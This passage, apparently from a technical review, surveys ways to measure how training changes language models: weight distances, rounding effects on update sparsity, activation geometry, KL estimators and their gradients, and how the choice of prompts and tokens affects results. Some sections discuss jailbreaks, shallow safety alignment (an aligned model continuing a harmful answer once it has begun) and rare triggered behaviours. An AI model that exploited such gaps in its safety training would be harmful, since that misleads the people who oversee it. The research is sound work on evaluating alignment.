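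Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, made a similar comparison for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They represented each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 texts. After centring, the squared distance between two such lists is roughly proportional to the KL divergence between the models. The paper then fitted a power law to each distance from a starting checkpoint:

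squared distance ∝ (training steps since the start)^c

An exponent of 2 describes movement in a straight line at constant speed. An exponent of 1 describes a random walk, in which squared distance grows in proportion to time because the steps have no common direction. If c is close to 0, the distance appears quickly and then hardly grows. Between training steps 120,000 and 130,000, the weights behaved almost like a random walk, while the outputs moved much more slowly. The last two columns follow from the exponents:

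| Pythia model size | Exponent, weights | Exponent, log-likelihoods | Growth in squared weight distance from 1,000 to 10,000 steps | Growth in squared log-likelihood distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6× | 1.4× |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8× | 1.6× |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1× | 1.6× |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9× | 1.8× |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3× | 2.1× |

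The logarithm doesn't explain the difference, since the output exponents changed by at most 0.01 when Kishino and colleagues repeated the fit with exponentiated values. An exponent describes how a distance grows, not how large it is. Each fit also covers only ten intervals of 1,000 steps late in pretraining, so it may not describe alignment training, which is shorter and has a new objective. The output exponent also rises with model size, so the gap may be smaller in much larger models.

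Kishino and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and they point to permutations of hidden neurons in particular. They call their analysis of the causes preliminary. Permutations seem an unlikely explanation for drift within a single run, because neurons would have to gradually trade places. A simpler possibility is that the outputs fluctuate around a nearly settled state while the weights keep drifting in directions that barely affect the outputs. The outputs of two checkpoints would then differ by about the same amount whether 1,000 or 10,000 steps separated them, which would give an exponent near zero.

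### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Researchers can count how many weights changed instead of measuring how far they moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of publicly released models from before and after each training stage. Update sparsity, the share of weights that stayed the same, was 68.5 to 96 percent for reinforcement learning, which in this paper includes DPO and similar methods, and 6 to 15 percent for SFT. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in the network.

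Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights were needed for training. They went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed in a full run. The result matched the fully trained model in 94 percent of its weights for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, and average test scores rose slightly. They concluded that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork, and suggested that this might be why it preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does.

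All these models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so an update to a weight of 0.02 must exceed roughly 0.00006 to change the stored value. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, a single step changes a weight by about 0.000003, a twentieth of that. If the program keeps only the bfloat16 value, the update is lost. Many training programs keep a more precise copy of the weight in float32, a 32-bit format, and round it to bfloat16 each time the model runs. The rounded value then changes after about twenty steps in the same direction, but may never change if the steps alternate in direction.

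Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attributed the sparsity to this rounding in *RL's Razor*, a paper mainly about forgetting. When they repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. They report this in a single paragraph without figures, but if sparsity can disappear without changing performance, it is unlikely to be what makes reinforcement learning work. The subnetwork experiment doesn't contradict this, because freezing weights whose updates would mostly be lost to rounding should produce nearly the same model.

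Zhu and colleagues replied that low precision amplifies a real bias in where updates land. They first corrected the count by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are closer together than that, so the rule misses some real changes. Using a test that detects any change in the stored value, Zhu and colleagues found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT, although its range now began much lower.

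They also confirmed that the sparsity depends on the size of the updates, since it largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But their training software accumulated updates in float32, so they argued that rounding alone couldn't explain which weights stayed the same. Their main evidence came from five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model and used different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one layer that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. The average ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for randomly placed changes. The updates tended to change small weights and not the weights that contribute most to each matrix's dominant directions.

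The visible changes clearly overlap across the five runs, but rounding could produce some of that overlap. Small weights have finer bfloat16 spacing, so an update of a given size is more likely to visibly change them, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues also tried the function-preserving rotations and head shuffles described above. In the layers they altered, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. This shows that the pattern depends on the starting weights, but not whether rounding is the reason, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are small. Comparing the unrounded float32 updates at each position would be a better test.

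Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning rotated the dominant directions of the weight matrices much less than SFT did, including in a comparison between models with similar mathematics scores. This evidence doesn't rely on counting changed weights, so there may well be a real difference between the two kinds of training, even though the percentage of unchanged weights is a poor measure of it.

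### What the number format does to the count

Measurements from 2026 separate the training updates from the format that stores them. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, wanted to send less data between the computers that train a model and those that generate its responses. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted how many weights changed at each synchronisation between the two groups of computers. They made the same count in four number formats:

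| Format | Weights that changed per synchronisation |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

At each synchronisation, nearly every weight changed in float32, but hardly any did in bfloat16. The share in bfloat16 stayed between 0.60 and 0.70 percent in all five reinforcement learning set-ups that Hu and colleagues tried. The earlier counts instead compared models from before and after a whole training stage. Over a full run, the share of changed weights is much higher than 0.6 percent, because small updates can accumulate in the float32 copy and eventually show up in bfloat16.

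Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explained why so few stored weights change at each step. They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99 percent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. An update to a weight w has to exceed roughly |w|/256 to change its bfloat16 value. They predicted from the sizes of the weights and an upper limit on Adam's steps that rounding would hide 95 to 98 percent of single-step updates. The calculation doesn't assume that updates favor particular locations, so most of the sparsity at a single step can be explained without such a bias.

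Their analysis also makes the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT harder to interpret. They identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity, and note that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower rate than SFT. In their tests, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. The released checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared differed in training recipe as well as method, so a higher learning rate could explain some of the denser change after SFT. An experiment that matched learning rate and training length would show how much.

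Rounding can also affect training itself. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training that updates bfloat16 weights directly needs a higher learning rate than float32 training, to make up for the increments lost to rounding. As the learning rate rises, a larger fraction of the intended update takes effect. So two runs with the same learning rate but different number formats can change the model differently.

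Euclidean distances between released checkpoints have a related problem. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with small learning rates moved bfloat16 weights by only about one representable step. At that scale, rounding determines much of the measured change. For a weight near 0.02, a true change of 0.00005 may be measured as zero, while a change of 0.00007 may be measured as 0.00012. The paper's merged models are stored in float32 because rounding them to bfloat16 measurably distorted the update. The paper also states the number format used for every accuracy score, since changing the format alone shifted accuracy. Reports of weight distance should also state the number format.

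### When activations change and behaviour does not

Different activations can also lead to the same answer. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models on data meant to make them helpful, harmless or both. They ran 750 fixed prompts through each checkpoint and treated the activation vector at the end of each prompt as a point. Persistent homology describes the shape of this cloud by connecting points within a growing distance of each other and recording the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. Only the distances between points matter, so rotating all the activations together doesn't change the result.

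The shape of the cloud of activations changed most early in training. Three of the models had received only pretraining beforehand, and they continued to refuse only 2 to 3 percent of harmful prompts throughout. The fourth, Phi-3, had already had instruction training, and its refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the data. For the first three models, measuring refusals alone would therefore have missed the change that fine-tuning made to their activations.

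Their outputs had changed, however. Malhotra and colleagues also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of successive checkpoints, and found that these probabilities changed during fine-tuning. The refusal rate was too coarse to reflect this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that activations can change without a visible change in one behaviour, but not that they can change without affecting the outputs.

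Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied only activations linked to repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop of text, and sycophancy, in which it adopts the user's stated opinion. For each behaviour, they selected the neurons that best predicted it and found the few directions that captured most of the variation in those neurons' activations. They then measured the overlap between these directions before and after training. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

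Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either SFT or DPO from the same base model. Averaged over the four cases, SFT left an overlap of 0.745 with the original directions and a mean angle of 25.07 degrees, while DPO left an overlap of 0.939 and an angle of 7.64 degrees. Applying DPO after SFT reduced the overlap further in every case. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry.

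The controlled comparison supports this for DPO, but DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so the result may not extend to reinforcement learning on a model's own responses. The experiment held constant the starting model and the way the training data were constructed, but not how much behaviour changed, so SFT might have moved the directions further partly because it changed behaviour more.

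### From internal contributions to the final state

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's internal calculations on a single prompt. Each transformer layer adds a vector to a running total called the hidden state. At every layer of the fine-tuned model, their method gives the current hidden state to both the original layer and the fine-tuned one. The original layer's output is the pretraining component P, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component F. Let P̄ and F̄ be the sums of these components up to a given layer, and let β be the largest value that the ratio

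‖F̄‖ / (‖P̄‖ + ‖F̄‖)

reaches at any layer, where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Nuti and colleagues prove that

‖final state of fine-tuned model − final state of original‖ ≤ L · S · (1 + K)ᴸ · β / (1 − β)

Here L is the number of layers, S is the largest output an original layer can produce, and K limits how much a layer can amplify a difference in its input. If fine-tuning contributes nothing at any layer, β is zero and the final states are identical. The largest possible difference between the final states approaches zero as β does.

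The bound is too loose to be a useful numerical estimate. With 32 layers, K = 1 and β = 0.01, it allows a difference of more than a billion times S. It also works in one direction only, because large internal contributions don't imply a large final difference. For example, fine-tuning might make an early layer add a vector that a later, unchanged layer removes, which leaves the final state the same as before. Such a change can still affect the rest of the response, because attention at later tokens uses the intermediate states of earlier ones.

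TuCo (tuning contribution) is a simplified form of this ratio. It uses only the sums over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to it. The evidence that it measures something relevant comes from experiments. Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component at every layer by factors from 0.75 to 1.25, which changed how often models agreed with various political and religious statements. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training) lowered TuCo. For Llama 2 13B, a randomly chosen successful attack had a lower TuCo than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 87 percent of the time.

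They also compared TuCo with a similar ratio based only on the difference between the two models' final hidden states. The test used Llama 2 7B and prompts with a growing number of example refusals, followed by a harmless question. As examples were added, the model soon began to refuse the question, and its next token stopped changing. The difference in final states initially fell, while TuCo rose.

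## How is KL between language models estimated, and how large is a given value?

Weights and activations can change a great deal while outputs barely change, so many researchers measure the change in outputs, usually with KL divergence. Nobody can compute the KL between two language models' whole responses exactly, because the definition sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the problem is hard even for some much simpler models of language. Researchers therefore estimate KL from samples, and the units they report it in can make the same change look very small or very large.

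### From tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio between two models' probabilities for it is a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over the trained model's responses gives

KL(trained ‖ reference) = Σₙ E[ KL( t(· | x, y₍<n₎) ‖ r(· | x, y₍<n₎) ) ]

Here t and r are the trained and reference models, x is the prompt, y₍<n₎ is the response before token n, and E is the average over responses sampled from the trained model. Each KL on the right concerns a single next token, so a program can compute it exactly by adding 50,000 terms. Only the average over the earlier tokens needs sampling. For forward KL, those tokens are sampled from the reference model instead. Some papers skip the sampling and average the per-token KL over a fixed set of texts, which measures how differently the two models continue those texts.

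Suppose the per-token KL averages 0.02 nats and each response has 500 tokens. A paper could report this as any of the following:

| Unit | Value |
|---|---|
| Nats per token | 0.02 |
| Bits per token | 0.029 |
| Bits per byte, at four bytes per token | 0.007 |
| Nats per response | 10 |
| Bits per response | 14.4 |

One nat is 1.44 bits. Bits per byte allow comparisons between models whose tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the KL over a whole response is 10 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the reference. A 500-token response reaches this ratio if the trained model makes each token about 2% more likely on average. At 10 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any outcome's probability between the two models to 224 percentage points, which is uninformative because probabilities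 can't differ by more than 100.

Even KL "per token" is ambiguous. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a total KL of 0.5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 10 nats. Averaging within each response first gives 0.03 nats per token. Pooling all the tokens gives about 0.01, because the long response counts for more.

### Estimating KL from samples

The simplest estimators need only the probabilities that the two models give to each sampled response. Let y be a response from the trained model and let w = r(y) / t(y). Three formulas are common:

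- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

In each case, the estimate of reverse KL is the average over the samples. k1 follows directly from the definition and is unbiased, meaning that it's right on average. But it is negative for any response that is more likely under the reference model than under the trained model, so a small batch can give a negative estimate, even though KL can't be negative. k2 is never negative, but it is biased.

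k3, which John Schulman proposed in a 2020 blog post, adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over the trained model's responses is Σ t(y) × r(y)/t(y) = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 remains unbiased. It is never negative either, because log w is at most w − 1. Amini and colleagues point out that none of this guarantees a lower variance than k1.

The earlier example of harmful answers shows when each formula works. The table gives the average of each estimator, with the standard deviation of a single sample in brackets:

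| | Harmful answers 50% → 60% | 1% → 11% | 11% → 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.020 | 0.169 | 0.081 |
| k1 | 0.020 (0.20) | 0.169 (0.78) | 0.081 (0.25) |
| k2 | 0.020 (0.004) | 0.321 (0.90) | 0.034 (0.29) |
| k3 | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.169 (0.46) | 0.081 (0.76) |

For the rise from 50 to 60 percent, k1 needs almost 10,000 samples to get its standard error down to a tenth of the KL, while k3 needs eight. When safety training cuts harmful answers from 11 to 1 percent, k3 is the noisiest of the three. Nearly all of its average comes from the one answer in a hundred that is still harmful, for which w = 11 and k3 = 7.6. A batch of 100 samples has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful answer, in which case k3 gives an estimate of 0.005 instead of the true KL of 0.081.

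Amini and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. They used DPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The average KL was 6.76 with k1, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one sample per prompt. With k3, the average was 6.28 and the standard deviation was 2.54. This problem came from negative reviews, which were likely under the original model but which the trained model almost never wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability in computing w, although samples that missed the rarest negative reviews could also have lowered it.

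They applied k3 to whole responses. Reinforcement learning software usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, which is also unbiased and involves much less extreme ratios. Two papers that report "k3" may therefore have used estimators with very different amounts of noise.

Amini and colleagues propose sampling responses from the trained model as before, but computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position instead of using only the sampled token. The estimate is the sum over tokens given earlier, with E replaced by an average over the sampled responses. Statisticians call this technique Rao-Blackwellisation. They prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's. It can't be negative, since every term is a KL. It takes little extra compute because both models calculate probabilities for the whole vocabulary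 anyway. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, which k1 could match only with about twice as many samples.

The choice of estimator also affected the trained models. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with k1 and 18 with the new estimator, varying the penalty strength β, and plotted reward against KL. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76 percent of the joint Pareto frontier and 95 percent of the part with a KL below 5. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, but it suggests that a training method can look worse on such a frontier partly because its KL estimates were noisier.

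Rounding causes error as well as sampling. When two distributions are almost identical, the positive and negative terms of a KL nearly cancel, and rounding error can be larger than the remainder. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. For simple one-variable distributions in float32, more than 85 percent of the results were off by at least 1 percent when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. In float16, the same was true near 10⁻³, a value that light fine-tuning could plausibly produce. At still smaller divergences, about 30 percent of the float32 results were negative. The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which only hides the error.

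These errors can affect training too. Yang and colleagues started a student network as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it only to minimise the KL between the two. The student should have stayed the same, but rounding errors in the gradient changed it until its most likely token differed from the teacher's in up to 97 percent of cases. The learning rate was high, but the test shows that a computed KL near zero needs checking before anyone cites it as evidence that nothing changed.

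### When an unbiased estimate gives a biased gradient

To penalise KL during training, a program needs its gradient as well as its value. Changing the weights changes the log-ratio for each response, and it also changes how often the model produces that response. For any estimator K, the gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log t(y)]

Some programs add K to the loss. Automatic differentiation then computes only E[∇K], because it can't follow the sampling step. Other programs subtract K from the reward, which gives only E[K ∇log t(y)]. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what each choice penalises when the responses come from the current model, and then trained models with all four combinations:

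| Estimator and placement | What the penalty acts on, on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Per-token forward KL | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus per-token forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the average gradient is Σ t(y) ∇log t(y) = Σ ∇t(y). This is zero, as in the derivation of the Fisher approximation, so the penalty adds only noise. With k3 in the loss, the term w adds −Σ r(y) ∇log t(y) at each token, which is the gradient of forward KL. With k3 in the reward, the penalty's average gradient is that of reverse KL minus that of forward KL. These two gradients are almost the same close to the reference model, so they nearly cancel and the penalty does little to keep the model from drifting away.

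GRPO popularised k3 in the loss. A training run described as using GRPO with "a KL penalty" may therefore have penalised forward KL on the trained model's own responses, even if the reported value is an unbiased estimate of reverse KL. The earlier examples show how much forward and reverse KL can differ for rare behaviour.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. For Qwen with β = 0.05, it scored 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. They conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. But the same β doesn't necessarily impose an equally strong penalty in both versions. Smaller values of β gave better scores,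 and k3 in the loss kept forward KL lower, so its lower scores may partly reflect a stronger penalty rather than a worse gradient.

### Comparing many models with log-likelihood vectors

Sampling responses for every pair of models becomes expensive when there are many models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) avoids this with the method that Kishino and colleagues later applied to Pythia. Each model's log-likelihood vector lists the log-probabilities it gives to the same N texts. For models i and j,

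2 KL(i, j) ≈ variance over texts x of [ log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x) ] ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N

where qᵢ is the vector of model i after centring, which subtracts the model's average over texts and then each text's average over models. Squared Euclidean distance, divided by the number of texts, thus approximates twice the KL. The paper's 1,018 models each needed one pass through the texts, instead of more than half a million pairwise comparisons.

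The formula works for the same reason that k2 is accurate for small changes. When two models are close, KL is about half the average squared log-ratio. The average log-ratio is so small that the average square is nearly equal to the variance.

The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the texts. It is symmetric, so it gives the same value for forward and reverse KL. Centring also removes any change that affects all the texts equally, so the measured distance would be zero if training made every text in the set ten times less likely.

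The paper tested the approximation by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version. Across texts, the squared distance had a correlation of 0.893 with the sum of the per-token KLs. For pairs drawn from 287 models, the correlation was 0.904, but this was with another approximation because the exact KL could not be obtained. These correlations show that the method puts model pairs in roughly the right order, but they don't show that its values are accurate. The paper notes that a token-level version of the method tends to overestimate KL.

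### How large is a given value?

Kishino and colleagues also used these vectors to build a scale for KL. Their texts came from the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, and averaged 972 bytes each:

| Models compared | Median KL, bits per byte | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
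| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Original and 8-bit version | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Original and 4-bit version | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

KL can be read as the extra length needed to encode one model's text with another model's probabilities. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts take about 0.71 bits per byte to encode, so 0.40 is a large addition. Pythia models that started from unrelated random weights ended up closer together than a typical fine-tuned model is to its base. But all the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so the method's assumption is most plausible for them, and their low KL may not hold for other text.

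The fine-tuning median is a poor guide to the size of any particular alignment step. It comes from 66 pairs of public models, including some that developers had adapted to medicine, translation or another language. The mean is nearly four times the median, so a few pairs must have changed far more than the rest. At the other extreme, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* lists a version of Llama 3 8B trained with ORPO, which learns from preference pairs as DPO does, at only 0.010 bits per byte from the base model.

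On this scale, 8-bit quantisation changes a model's outputs slightly more than fine-tuning does. This is surprising because quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, is supposed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Direct measurements of per-token KL give much smaller values. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B with the originals on Wikipedia text. The versions classed as near-baseline had a KL of at most 0.064 nats per token for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.02 and 0.01 bits per byte, or 20 to 45 times smaller than 0.44. The two papers use different models, texts and quantisation methods, but the gap is so wide that the vector method probably overstates the effect of quantisation.

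Another result from Kishino and colleagues supports this. Quantisation shifted the vectors of related models in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 for Llama 2 models (1 means exactly the same direction). The average was still 0.67 for models chosen regardless of family. Independent rounding errors would not produce such agreement. The 8-bit method may have a systematic effect on the probabilities, or the software may have run the original and quantised models differently. Comparing exact per-token KL on the same models and texts would help to settle this.

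Per-token values have a more useful reference point. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbed models by varying amounts and found that accuracy stayed at its baseline while KL was below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL. The perturbations had no particular target, so the threshold may not hold for training aimed at one behaviour.

A given KL also doesn't indicate whether a change was good or bad. Nikolić and colleagues divided changed answers into those that became correct and those that became wrong. If v of N answers changed and a fraction f of these became correct, then

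new score = old score + v(2f − 1)/N

If 20 of 100 answers change, the score stays the same when 10 improve and 10 get worse, but drops by 20 points when all 20 get worse. Across all the quantised versions, a higher KL went with a lower score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the near-baseline versions, the correlations were only 0.00 and −0.24, partly because the paper sets the cutoff for this group at the KL below which the correlation is no longer significant. But below the same cutoff, KL still tracked the number of changed answers, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55. So even if quantisation and fine-tuning had the same KL, they could have very different effects on quality.

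The choice of texts also limits how well the scale applies to alignment training. Alignment training mostly changes how a model replies to users, while the Pile consists largely of documents and code. A chat model might continue a research paper much as its base model would, yet answer a request very differently. Kishino and colleagues got nearly the same KL values from a new sample of Pile texts, but they did not test other kinds of text.

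Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, adapted the method to chat. They recorded the log-probability that each of 552 models gave to stored responses, given the prompts. The method now assumes that both models in a comparison are close to the distribution that produced the stored responses, and preference training can make that assumption less accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3, DPO lowered the average log-probability of responses in the Tulu 3 dataset from −125.7 to −149.7. Centring removes this kind of average shift, so the resulting distance would leave out part of DPO's effect. The choice of prompts to average over can also matter as much as the estimator.

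### Rewording and changes of meaning

KL doesn't account for meaning, so harmless rewording can make it large. If a model answers a question about France with "The capital is Paris" 99 percent of the time and "Paris is the capital" 1 percent of the time, and training swaps these rates, the reverse KL is 4.5 nats.

Researchers can instead compare what responses mean by using an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 benchmark questions to 32 models and embedded every response. The distance between two models was the average Euclidean distance between their embedded responses to the same prompt:

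D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖e(response of model A to prompt i) − e(response of model B to prompt i)‖

This method needs no probabilities or weights, so it works for models available only through an API. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, at a distance of about 6.8, while GPT-2's average distance from the other models was 88.5. Three other embedding models ordered the model pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93. Comparing the sets of token vectors within responses, instead of one averaged vector per response, gave a correlation of 0.98 with the original ordering.

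Two responses sampled at random from the same model usually differ, so embedding distance is positive even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers who use it to measure the effect of training should therefore sample the reference model twice and report the distance between the two sets of responses as a baseline. With one response per prompt, as in the work of Qiao and colleagues, embedding distance will also usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers. KL computed from full probabilities can reflect a change in such behaviour even if no sample contains it.

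Averaging a response into one vector can hide small but important changes, such as a wrong dose in otherwise identical medical advice. The encoder that Qiao and colleagues used also accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so a change near the end of a long answer may not affect the distance. A large KL with an embedding distance near the baseline is consistent with harmless rewording, but someone has to read or grade the responses to confirm it.

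## Does it matter which prompts and tokens the distance is measured on?

Every output distance between two language models is an average over a set of text. The researcher chooses the prompts, which model or person writes the responses, and which positions in those responses count. Two researchers who choose differently can measure the same pair of models correctly and report values that differ by a factor of a thousand.

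### A large change on one prompt in 10,000

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on only one prompt in 10,000. On that prompt, the reference model gave a certain harmful answer about once in 22,000 tries, and the trained model always gives it. The reverse KL on that prompt is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is about 10/10,000 = 0.001 nats.

| Prompts used for the measurement | Mean KL, nats per response |
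|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts that happen to miss the rare one | 0 |
| All prompts, weighted by how often people use them | 0.001 |
| 1,000 random prompts that include the rare one once | 0.01 |
| A test set in which one prompt in ten is the rare one | 1 |
| The rare prompt alone | 10 |

If training changes a model's responses to only one prompt in 10,000, about 90 percent of random samples of 1,000 prompts would miss that prompt and show no change. A researcher would need about 30,000 random prompts for a 95 percent chance of including it.

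The mean KL limits how many prompts can change a lot. Because KL is never negative, the share of prompts with a KL of at least c is at most the mean divided by c (Markov's inequality). With a mean of 0.001 nats, at most one prompt in 10,000 can have a KL of 10 nats or more. But a single prompt can still have any KL, however large, if it is rare enough to keep the mean low.

Even the limit on numbers holds only while people keep using the same mix of prompts. If a new mix uses each prompt at most M times as often as the old one, then

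mean KL on the new mix ≤ M × mean KL on the old mix

In the example, if someone discovers the rare prompt and sends nothing else, M is 10,000 and the mean becomes 10 nats. A low average on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the average will be low for users who are looking for failures.

A maximum would guarantee a limit on the distance for every prompt. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines δ as the largest per-token KL over all possible contexts, and uses it to bound the KL of a whole response by δ times its number of tokens. If δ were 0.001 nats, no 500-token response could have a KL above 0.5 nats on any prompt. But nobody can check every possible context, and the largest value in a test set may be far below the true maximum.

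Quantiles are easier to estimate and show whether a few prompts account for most of the change. They can still miss very rare cases. In the example, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are both zero.

Separate prompt sets are usually more practical. A researcher can report one KL for ordinary requests, another for dangerous ones and a third for known jailbreaks, much as Springer and colleagues compute a separate Fisher matrix for each skill. Which set matters depends on the purpose. Researchers have used KL on a new task's prompts to predict forgetting, and KL on the alignment data to predict whether safety survives further training. Even with several sets, the measurement misses changes that appear only in response to a trigger nobody thought to include.

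### Most tokens hardly change

Averaging over token positions can hide just as much. If a 500-token response has an average KL of 0.02 nats per token, training may have shifted the model's predictions slightly and evenly at every token, or by 2 nats at each of the first five tokens and not at all after that. Both total 10 nats, but the average over the first five tokens is 0.02 nats in the first case and 2 nats in the second.

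Training can change a model's predictions much more at some tokens than at others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. On the trained models' own answers to competition mathematics problems, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other. For both, the divergence was highest at the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. A version trained with SFT differed from the base model throughout the response, though more near the start.

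The few changed tokens had a large effect. When the base model wrote the answers but the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, the answers gradually recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gains.

The same KL can also have different consequences at different positions. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change at one token enters the context of every later token, so a change at the start can redirect the whole response. Its training method therefore limits a weighted average of KL over the response so far. If the early tokens have already changed a lot, later ones are allowed to change less.

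### Safety training and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used per-token KL to find where in a response safety training had changed a model. They compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Their test set had 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position in these answers, they gave both models the same preceding text and computed KL(aligned model ‖ base model) for the next token.

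For both pairs of models, KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The result depends on using harmful answers that another model wrote. The aligned models rarely produce such text, so the usual RLHF penalty, which averages over their own responses, would give these later positions almost no weight.

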